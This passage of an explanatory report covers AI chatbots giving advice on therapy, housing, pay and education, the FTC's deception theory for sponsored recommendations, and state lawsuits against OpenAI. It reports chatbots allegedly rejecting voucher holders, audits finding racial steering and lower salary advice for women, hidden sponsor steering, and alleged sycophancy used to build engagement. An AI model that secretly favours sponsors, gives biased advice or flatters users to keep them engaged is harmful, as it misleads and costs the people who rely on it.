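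The best-known trial of AI therapy also found a benefit. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth gave about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, and put the others on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot's depressed users. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it, which is still a substantial difference for people who would otherwise have had to wait.

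Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that the Therabot team first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, and that these models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The researchers then had experts write the training conversations by hand. During the trial, staff read Therabot's messages and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The result is good evidence for a carefully built and supervised chatbot, but weak evidence for a general-purpose chatbot or a "therapist" character that an unknown user wrote quickly.

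### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that treats illness. By 6 November 2025, when its digital-health advisers met, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee's chair said the meeting was not about general-purpose chatbots.

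The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical product: a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. The advisers saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas and others with little access to care, but worried that the chatbot would make things up or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly because a physical illness can cause psychiatric symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse. They also suggested a one-tap button for reaching help.

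One limitation of the Therabot trial is that it compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which the advisers thought may not be an ideal comparison. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so part of the chatbot's benefit may come from attention or hope. Comparing the chatbot with a human therapist, or with a chatbot that makes pleasant conversation, would be a harder test.

The agency then imagined removing the safeguards one at a time, first by selling the chatbot without a prescription, then by letting it diagnose depression by itself, and finally by letting it treat several conditions in people who had never seen a clinician. The advisers were more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate or severe depression. They mentioned self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot among the risks, and wanted independent researchers to run long, high-quality trials. For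 children, they wanted large trials run by specialists and versions designed for each age group.

Members of the public disagreed about how much of this a company should have to do. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the support app Ash, argued that wellness chatbots like Ash pose little risk and that existing policy covers them. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, and that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning label. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself against patients it had harmed.

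The FDA has moved slowly since. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). It received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). By late September, its list of authorised AI devices had grown to 1,614, and still none used generative AI for mental health, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app maker.

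Whether a health chatbot faces FDA review depends largely on what the company says it is for. Moen notes that the FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products, revised in January 2026, covers claims about managing stress but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. A company that tests its chatbot on patients and advertises it as a treatment therefore faces FDA review, while a competitor can sell a similar chatbot for "stress" without running a trial.

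## Decisions about housing, work and education

Researchers know much more about biased advice on housing, work and education than about recommendations that companies are paid to make. A chatbot may suggest a lower salary target to a woman than to a man because of patterns in its training text. It may also recommend an expensive course to her because the college pays the chatbot's company for each new student. She loses money either way, but the developer has to correct the model to fix the bias, while the company has to give up the college's money, or at least disclose it, to address the paid recommendation.

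The FTC's 2023 warning covers steering people "deliberately or not" because neither the deception test nor the unfairness test requires intent. A biased answer is unlawful only if it meets one of those tests.

### A chatbot that turned renters away

Landlords use leasing chatbots to answer questions, send application forms and arrange viewings, especially when the office is closed. A landlord gains if the chatbot fills flats quickly and at high rents, or discourages tenants who would create more paperwork. Listing sites can charge landlords for a better position.

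In the best-documented case, Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman, wanted to rent a flat near Chicago from Harbor Group, a national landlord. She planned to use a housing choice voucher (Section 8), a federal subsidy that helps poorer households pay their rent. According to her lawsuit, Harbor's chatbot told her that the company would not accept the voucher.

Richardson and Open Communities, a local fair-housing group, sued in September 2023. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleged that Harbor and PERQ, which supplied the chatbot, had programmed it to detect and reject voucher holders. Black households make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois, so the group argued that the policy discriminated by race. Open Communities (2024) says it had investigated the chatbot's replies at more than 100 properties. The Daily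 Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024) reports that renters who had started their search on the property site Trulia received the blanket refusal.

The parties settled in January 2024. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, Harbor agreed not to deny anyone housing solely because they use a voucher and to report its voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ promised that its bots would not automatically turn voucher holders away. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on the allegations.

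If the allegations are true, the refusal was a deliberate choice rather than an accident of training. But no seller was paying for Richardson to go elsewhere, so the case is a poor example of commercial steering.

A leasing chatbot can also disadvantage people without refusing them. Jinbo Chen, the founder of a company that develops leasing AI, gives a hypothetical example in which two renters ask about the same flat on a Saturday. One asks about a balcony and immediately gets an application link. The other asks about wheelchair access, and the chatbot cautiously promises a call on Monday, by which time the flat has gone. Chen has a product to sell, but a landlord could easily check for this problem. Outsiders could check too. *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that they can question a leasing chatbot remotely, quickly and anonymously.

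### What steering means in fair-housing law

Long before chatbots existed, fair-housing lawyers used the word "steering" for directing clients towards some neighbourhoods and away from others because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability or family status. An estate agent who does this breaks the Fair Housing Act, even if she earns the same commission wherever her clients live. To detect steering, fair-housing groups send an agent two testers with similar incomes and needs but, for example, different races, and compare what she offers them.

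A test of whether a chatbot steers renters for profit would instead compare what it tells the same renter when a landlord has paid and when he has not. A chatbot may push a sponsor's flats equally on renters of all races, or it may send Black families to poorer areas without anyone paying for it. It could also do both, for instance if it learned from past rentals that some groups accept higher rents.

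The law has also covered policies that harm one group disproportionately, even when nobody meant to discriminate. In 2026, the federal housing department proposed withdrawing its rule on such cases, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026). Private groups could still bring cases, and Chen notes that they handled 74% of housing-discrimination complaints in 2024, while the department handled less than 5%.

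### Which neighbourhoods, and which flats

Samad and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American advocacy group, built on a 2024 audit of GPT-4 by Liu and others. That audit found that the model often recommended majority-Black areas to Black users and majority-white areas to white users. Samad's team asked seven models to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. Their prompts either described the user as Black, Hispanic or white or didn't mention race. They checked whether, for example, zip codes with more Black residents came up more often for Black users.

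When the prompt gave only the user's race, at least one model in every city steered each group towards areas where more people of that race lived. Usually only one of the seven models steered Black users this way, but more did in Los Angeles. Typically, more models steered users when the prompt also described what they wanted. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly recommended majority-Black areas on the South Side to Black users looking for a family home, and many of these areas scored low on an index of economic opportunity. The two models mostly recommended the North Side to other users with the same preferences. A request about budget and distance produced little steering outside Houston, probably because it left less room for assumptions about what kind of place would suit the user.

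The study tested models that were already old when it appeared, and few people state their race when they ask about flats. The opportunity index also scores high rents as a positive, though tenants might see them as a drawback. But no seller took part in the experiment, so the models had learned this bias.

A newer study, *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), found almost no difference by renters' identity. Lo gave three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic 120 real New York listings at a time and asked for recommendations for invented renters. Of 48 comparisons between renters who differed only in an identity cue, such as a name or a voucher, only one showed a difference, which slightly favoured voucher holders.

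The two results are compatible because Lo's models chose from a fixed list, while Samad's could name any part of the city. A renter is therefore probably more at risk of racial steering when she asks where to look than when she asks which flats on a list to see. The results may also differ because the newer models are better.

Lo did find a different problem, which affected everyone. The models nearly always respected the renter's budget, number of bedrooms and maximum commute. But for 39% of the flats they recommended, the same list contained another that was cheaper and closer to work and had at least as many bedrooms. This alternative was typically $900 a month cheaper. Lo could not compare floor area or condition, so some of the cheaper flats may have been smaller or in worse condition. The 39% figure also depends heavily on how many suitable flats are on the list, and it ranged from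 about 18% to 51% in other versions of the test.

Telling the models that rent mattered most made them pick cheaper flats, but these still cost about $600 a month more than the five cheapest suitable ones. In the flight experiments, asking for the cheapest acceptable option almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, but those chatbots had far fewer options to compare. Lo's models included the cheapest flat in 94% of their answers when they had ten suitable flats to compare, but in only 54% when they had eighty. Renters may do better if they first filter the listings on an ordinary website and then give the chatbot a short list.

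These errors would also make paid steering harder to notice. If a chatbot with no sponsor often recommends flats that cost hundreds of dollars too much, a renter has no reason to suspect that landlords are paying for the recommendations when another chatbot does the same. Neither audit tested a product that accepts payment from landlords, and there is little public evidence on whether such products favour landlords who pay.

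### How much pay to ask for

People ask chatbots which jobs suit them, how to prepare for an interview and how much money to ask for. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 advice requests from fictional job candidates who differed in sex but had the same qualifications.

In the larger of Born and colleagues' two experiments, only a first name and pronouns revealed the candidate's sex. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap was $1,594 with Llama 3.3 and $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. If a woman asked for the recommended salary, got it, and then received a 3% rise every year, the gap would cost her about $18,000 over ten years with Llama and about $182,000 with Claude. Those sums are probably too high, because employers often agree to less than a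 candidate asks for. Born and colleagues also did not test whether anyone follows the advice.

Among the other terms to negotiate, the models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. When 500 American adults rated the same terms, the ones the models favoured for women tended to be those that people associate with looking after a family.

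One defence of the models is that women, on average, value flexible work more, so the advice may suit many of them. Born and colleagues reply that the candidates had said nothing about their families or wishes, and that applying a group average to such a person is discrimination even if the average is right. The defence is also weaker for the salary gap than for parental leave. A woman may accept less money for flexible hours, but she would want to make that trade herself rather than start by asking for a lower salary.

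An earlier test on older models found differences by origin. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked models what salary a user should request for jobs in Denver, and described the user by sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. About 28% of the comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. The models tended to suggest higher salaries for an "expatriate" and lower ones for a "refugee", and often suggested less for women than for men. But when the researchers had the models take on the same identities and answer exam questions, the scores hardly differed. A developer who checks only for differences in exam scores could miss the bias in salary advice.

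A user can ask again in a new conversation without giving her name. But as Sorokovikova and colleagues point out, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may already include her sex and where she comes from, and she may not think to turn the memory off.

The pay audits are good evidence of bias, but not of commercial steering. Employers gain when women ask for less, but there is no sign that any employer paid for these answers.

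### Recruiting chatbots and "AI" businesses

Employers also run their own chatbots, which screen applicants, answer their questions and arrange interviews. Applicants may treat such a chatbot as a helpful guide to the job, although it serves the employer's interests. It could ask what salary someone expects before revealing the range, or describe a sales job without mentioning that most of the pay is commission. These examples are inferred from employers' incentives and do not show how often this happens. The pay audits offer little evidence on this because they tested general-purpose models, not employers' own systems.

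The FTC has acted against several companies that used AI to sell a way of earning a living. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI and related services to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company made false claims about how profitable the investment would be and falsely promised refunds. The proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators would have to pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

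In another case, a court banned a man named Rozenfeld and his companies from selling business opportunities and imposed a judgment of more than $15.7 million, also partly suspended, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*. Ecommerce Empire Builders, which told people they could make millions, agreed to a similar ban in May 2025, according to the FTC.

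In these cases AI was part of the sales pitch and the alleged lies were about the business on offer, so the cases don't show that a chatbot talked anyone into buying. They do show which answers would be dangerous if a chatbot gave them. Federal rules require sellers of business opportunities to provide disclosure documents and a statement supporting any claim about earnings. A chatbot that told an unemployed man he could make $10,000 a month from an automated online shop would be making such a claim, and he might trust it more than he would trust an advert. The small sum that Air AI's operators have to pay also shows how little a victim can expect to recover.

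### Chatbots that sell courses

Colleges use chatbots to answer applicants' questions and to keep in touch with people who have shown an interest. In an experiment at Georgia State University, messages from a chatbot helped incoming students complete the necessary tasks and enrol on time.

A college that depends on tuition fees has a reason to use the same persistence on people who would be better off elsewhere. ConversionIQ, which sells chatbots to colleges, advertises that it ties every conversation to the college's business targets: "Revenue per lead, show rate, retention, every reply has a target". In *Beyond chatbots* (Bhaskara and Smith, 2024), the company CollegeVine presented results from "AI recruiters" at 75 colleges. Firms that recruit students from abroad also promise colleges more enrolments, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No humans, no hassle’ but does AI for overseas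 admissions work?* (2025). Such marketing does not show that a chatbot has led anyone to enrol in a bad course.

The nearest documented case is Career Step, an online school in Georgia that trained people for healthcare jobs and aimed its advertising at soldiers and their spouses. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief*, the school began using Aktify in June 2022, an AI system that texted people who had asked for information. The software identified what a person was asking, picked the closest of several replies the school wrote in advance, and connected them to a salesperson by phone. The salespeople earned commission and could get a bonus for enrolling people with military connections, who brought government funding.

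The courses cost between $1,899 and $4,299. Career Step claimed that 84% of its graduates found jobs in their field, but that figure came from an optional survey. Of the 9,330 people who enrolled in 2020, 2,126 finished and 505 answered the survey. Only 34% of the respondents, or about 172 people, said they had a job. Others may have found work without answering, but the school had no good basis for its claim. Career Step settled the case in 2024 for $43.5 million, including $27.8 million in cancelled debt and $15.7 million in cash, according to the FTC.

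Most of the false claims quoted in the complaint came from the school's website and staff, while the AI texts started the conversation. A modern chatbot could also do the selling. That might make false claims easier to stop, because the school would have a full record of each conversation, but the chatbot could also talk to thousands of people at once, without a break.

Two other cases, neither about a chatbot, suggest what might go wrong when people ask one about paying for their education. Sollers College had to cancel $3.4 million in student debt over false job-placement claims, and the FTC also accused it of using unlawful agreements under which students paid with a share of their future income. In May 2025, the FTC announced a permanent ban on a debt-relief operation that had falsely offered to take over people's student loans and get them forgiven. A firm that charges for worthless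 help with loans could afford to pay well for a chatbot's recommendation, and a worried graduate might not know that applying for the government's own relief programmes is free.

Students who ask for help with an assignment may also get a sales pitch. Some models whose instructions included sponsors mentioned paid study services even after solving the problem.

### Advice on where to study

General-purpose chatbots can influence students' choice of college before they contact any college. eCampus News' *This is the last old college admissions cycle* (2026) reports a survey in which 18% of students said they had ruled out a college because of what AI told them. Some surely had good reasons, such as the fees, so the figure is evidence that students act on AI advice but doesn't show that the advice was bad.

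Colleges' own chatbots often give wrong information. When reporters tested several in California, the one at East Los Angeles College gave the wrong opening hours for the financial aid office, according to The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026). A student at Fresno City College got correct information about free food on campus only when she mistyped her question. A college gains nothing from hiding its food pantry, so these are clearly errors, but they can still be expensive for a student who misses out on financial aid.

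Advice about where to study can also be biased. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked three small open models to suggest master's programmes for invented students from 40 countries. Between 52% and 80% of the recommended universities were in the United States or Britain. When the prompt described the student's finances as "low-class", Mistral's model suggested universities with a reputation score about 41% lower than those it suggested for "high-class" students. Cheaper universities may suit a poorer student, but the prompt asked where the student had a good chance of admission, and family income is a poor guide to that.

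Models do not always repeat familiar prejudices. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that they set lower expectations for low-income students when planning for graduation, but in college counselling they rated Black women above a student whose demographics were not specified.

The preference for American and British universities probably comes from the training text, which contains much more about them. However, many universities in those countries pay agents a commission for each foreign student, and a chatbot that took such commissions might well produce the same list. The recommendations alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the preference comes from training text or commissions.

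### An audit that could find paid steering

A better test would vary only whether the landlord paid to promote a flat. A landlord with many similar flats could buy promotion on a listing service for a random half of them. Researchers posing as renters would then ask the service's chatbot for a flat and count how often it recommended promoted and unpromoted ones, leaving out advertisements in labelled boxes. Because the landlord would choose the promoted flats at random, any clear difference would be due to the payment.

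Lo tested models directly because, in a finished product, it is hard to tell whether the model overlooked a cheap flat or the search system never passed it on. That distinction matters less here because the renter pays the same rent whichever one steered them, and the audit would detect steering by either.

The researchers would need about 1,100 conversations in each group, spread over many flats, to detect a rise from 20% to 25% in how often the chatbot recommended a flat. Lo made nearly 10,000 requests for $57, although questioning a finished product would be slower. The researchers could vary the renter's name or income in the same conversations to measure bias separately and find out whether the chatbot pushes promoted flats harder on some people than on others. They should also record the rent and commute of every flat the chatbot could have offered, to work out how much worse off the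 steering would leave a renter.

The same method would work for courses and job adverts wherever a college or employer can openly buy promotion. It would miss private deals. To find those, a regulator would have to ask for the payment records.

A college's own chatbot needs a different test, because people expect it to recommend the college. Testers could present themselves as the same applicant, once with a $4,000 military grant and once paying for herself, and see whether the chatbot pursues her more persistently or offers her more extras when she has the grant. They could also ask the chatbot what share of students finish and find work, and compare its answers with the figures the school reports to its regulator. Career Step, for example, told Utah's regulator that 13% of its students had completed their course in the year to October 2022.

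## Whether existing consumer law reaches a chatbot's steering

No American court appears to have decided whether a company breaks consumer law when its chatbot favours a sponsor without telling users. The tests for deception and unfairness are broad enough to cover a simple case, but they are harder to apply to more complicated ones.

Suppose a shopping app advertises its chatbot with the line "Tell me what you need and I'll find your best buy". A woman asks for a quiet vacuum cleaner for a small flat. Two models would suit her equally well, one at $180 and the other at $260. The maker of the $260 model pays the app for every sale, and the system prompt instructs the chatbot to recommend that model without mentioning the payment. The chatbot describes the model's noise and weight accurately and calls it her best buy, and she orders it.

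### Applying the two tests

For a deception claim, the FTC would need to show a representation or omission that is likely to mislead. "Your best buy" is an opinion, but an opinion can deceive if the speaker misstates its basis. The chatbot implied that it had picked the vacuum cleaner to suit her, when it had picked it because of a payment.

Whether a reasonable shopper would take the recommendation as impartial depends on the setting. She would expect the maker's own website to promote its products, but she would not expect that from an app that promises to search on her behalf. Most people in Salvi's bookshop experiment did not notice the steering, and she probably would not either. Materiality is easy to show, because the hidden arrangement cost her $80.

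An unfairness claim does not depend on what the app promised, but it requires a substantial injury. The FTC has long counted a small loss to many people as substantial, and 20,000 such sales would cost buyers $1.6 million. The app's operator could reply that commissions pay for a free service, which is a good argument against banning them but a poor defence of hiding them. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the woman could not reasonably have avoided the loss, because she could have looked up vacuum cleaners elsewhere even though she could not see the system prompt.

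The FTC has brought a similar case over a website without a chatbot. In 2020, LendEDU, which compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle allegations that it sold places in rankings it called objective. Because the case settled, no court tested the theory, but there is no obvious reason the same conduct would be lawful in a chatbot's reply.

### Changing one fact at a time

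The table gives the likely strength of each claim as the facts change. These are judgements, not rulings.

| What changes | Deception claim | Unfairness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Strong | Fairly strong |
| A clear label beside the recommendation reveals the payment | Weak, unless the chatbot still makes a false claim | Weak |
| Nobody intended the result | Depends on what the app promised | Little changed |
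| Both prices are on the screen | Slightly weaker | Much weaker |

A label such as "Sponsored: we earn a commission on this model" would remove most of the deception claim, because the woman would know about the payment. It would also weaken the unfairness claim, since she could protect herself by looking elsewhere. It would not excuse a false statement by the chatbot that the $260 model was quieter.

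In Salvi's experiment, however, labels made little difference to what people chose, so a company could satisfy the law with a label and still keep most of the extra sales. The FTC's best reply would be that a label is not clear enough if few people take it in, and it could test this by asking real users what they understood.

Now suppose nobody told the chatbot to favour the more expensive product, but it learned to do so because the company trained it on completed sales. Deception does not require intent, and a company needs a reasonable basis for what it advertises. A company that promised its app would find the best buy, but never checked whether the chatbot did so, would have no such basis. Without that promise, the FTC would have to argue that the company should have told people how it trained the chatbot, which is a less familiar kind of omission.

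Intent matters more for refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from recovering consumers' money through its usual route to court. If a deceptive or unfair practice breaks no specific rule, the main remaining route requires the agency to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that never looked at what its chatbot had learned might have to change the chatbot but could keep the money.

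In the last variation, the app shows both vacuum cleaners and their prices side by side. The woman can still be misled about why the chatbot recommends one, and she may take the higher price as a sign of quality. But the company behind the app now has a good argument that she could have avoided the loss. On this point, courts have asked whether consumers had both a reason to expect the harm and a means of avoiding it. She had the means, but little reason to use them after asking a chatbot to compare the products for her. Someone choosing a course or a medical treatment often lacks the means as well.

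### Who answers for the output

The best-known ruling on who is responsible for what a chatbot says came in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt. After his grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page that contradicted this.

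Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. He found that it owed its customers reasonable care, had not taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused Moffatt a loss. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable because he had no reason to think that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

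The decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia doesn't bind other courts, and the case concerned a mistake, not steering. But the reasoning fits the shopping app well. The company behind the app chose the chatbot, wrote its instructions and made the promise, so it is responsible for the recommendation, and the woman doesn't have to find out whose model the chatbot runs on.

The model's developer would be harder to hold liable if, like Rytr, it had supplied a general tool and did not know about the sponsor. It would be more likely to be liable if it had trained the preference into the model or made false claims that the app repeated. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so the question of a separate developer's liability does not arise.

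### The FTC's proposed statement

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a much broader theory of deception. According to Steptoe, the FTC reasons that by marketing AI systems as tools for solving people's problems, companies represent, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems give the best output reasonably achievable with the technology. Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. The FTC concludes that companies are likely to deceive people if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure (quoted by Reed Smith).

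The theory would help the woman with the vacuum cleaner. Even if the app had dropped its slogan, the FTC could argue that the app had implicitly promised to answer her question and had pursued a sponsor's interests instead. A disclosure would protect the app only if it were prominent, and it would have to be more prominent the further the practice departed from what users expect, as Spencer Fane (2026) explains.

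The proposal also targets state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models", which President Trump directed the FTC to address in a December 2025 executive order. The agency chose Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example. According to Steptoe's summary, the FTC reads that law as requiring AI companies to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for one group than for another. The FTC argues that a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers conflicts with the FTC Act and is therefore overridden by federal law.

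Civil-rights and consumer groups object that correcting bias is not a distortion. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, NCLC accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

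The salary audits support their objection. Models suggested lower pay to women than to men with the same qualifications. A developer that removes the gap gives women better advice about what salary to ask for, so it is hard to see whom it has deceived. Other corrections are more debatable. A developer that altered a factual answer about history to make it more uplifting would be closer to what the FTC describes.

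### Free speech and missing victims

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment. They rely heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a disclaimer.

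Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the agency declined to make that kind of judgement in 2004, when it refused to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself. The article also describes Truthly, a chatbot whose company advertises its Catholic outlook and says it tells users the truth. The company discloses the bias, but the FTC might decide that the two claims confuse people.

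The critics' other main objection is that the FTC has not shown that anyone was misled. Techdirt points out that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that it cites no survey or complaint data about what users expect. The proposal quotes xAI promoting Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic promoting Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and the three groups argue that these are different promises that consumers can choose between.

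This objection holds only in part, because the FTC does not have to identify a deceived consumer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in its comment. But the FTC does have to prove a misleading representation or omission. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the agency cannot assume such a representation exists. If an implied claim isn't evident from the company's own words, the FTC needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers infer it.

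Sayyed's point is a serious problem for a theory about all AI systems, but it matters little for the shopping app, which explicitly promised a best buy. For an assistant that makes no such promise, the FTC could commission a survey of what people think determines its recommendations.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urge the FTC to return to its core work of protecting consumers. EFF and its partners support some disclosure, including one option they consider constitutionally safer: requiring companies to publish their system prompts, since the text already exists and nobody has to profess a belief. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publication would expose the instruction in the vacuum-cleaner case but not a preference the model learned in training.

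FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington national-security think tank, also offers some support for the FTC's premise. It treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer-protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help.

The FTC does not appear to have replied to the critics. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the consultation closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final policy statement by early December. Even if it adopts one, a court would decide for itself what the FTC Act means, since, as the law firm BCLP (2026) notes, a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

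### The states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone to court while the FTC considers its proposal. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable when it was none of these.

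Florida points to advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's healthcare, and to Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It alleges that the advertisements failed to mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. The chat window has long carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. But Florida's statute requires its courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, and under the FTC's approach a later warning may not make up for a misleading advertisement.

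The state also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win trust. ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, allegedly drew users "further and further into engagement" by simulating a personal connection. Florida describes sycophancy as a design feature and alleges that the chatbot acts like a friend so that adolescents will keep using it. The state cites a survey in which 23% of teenagers who used AI chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. The survey covered AI chatbots in general, so it is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

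OpenAI could also challenge some of Florida's evidence about bad advice. Florida cites the Oxford medical trial to argue that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. But the models did far better in that trial when researchers gave them the cases directly, so OpenAI could blame the errors on details that users left out. Florida could reply that a company that promotes its chatbot for health questions should make it ask for those details.

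Florida alleges that ChatGPT gave incorrect tax advice and told a user, "You do NOT need a CPA" (a certified public accountant). It then asserts the three elements of unfairness in a single sentence: the harm is substantial, outweighs the benefits and could not reasonably be avoided. The state will need much more to prove them. For example, people can check tax advice, and many users surely benefit from it.

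The suit has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and consumer-protection claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The statute allows those penalties only if the company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. According to EPIC, the state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

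### Eight suits in one day

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their suits and use the same lawyers, and that long passages of the suits are identical.

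The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also allege that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. The alleged results include dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with suicide and violence.

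Some allegations differ by state. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (Associated Press, 2026). *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings. The states rely on their consumer-fraud acts, such as the Iowa Consumer Fraud Act and the Kansas Consumer Protection Act, and Montana adds a claim under its privacy law.

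When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the suits, she quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and said, "We refuse to accept that." The unfairness test allows some harm if the benefits are greater, so Altman's argument is relevant to the unfairness claim. It is not a defence to deception, because a product's benefits do not entitle a company to make false statements about its safety.

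OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, although no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. It wants states to make rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". New protections may reduce future harm, but they do not show whether OpenAI's earlier statements to parents were true.

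California then sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these states' claims.

The suits may show whether consumer law covers a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking. They will reveal little about how the law treats sponsored recommendations, because none of the main allegations is that a seller's payment led ChatGPT to recommend something. A separate investigation by a group of states could reveal more about commercial steering. The states served OpenAI with a subpoena in June that covers advertising, user engagement and retention, according to a source quoted in the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys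 general, source says*.

### How courts have treated the main defences

A chatbot company can argue that its chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the Setzer family's suit against Character.AI, Florida federal judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including one under the state's deceptive-practices act. The parties settled before a higher court could review the question.

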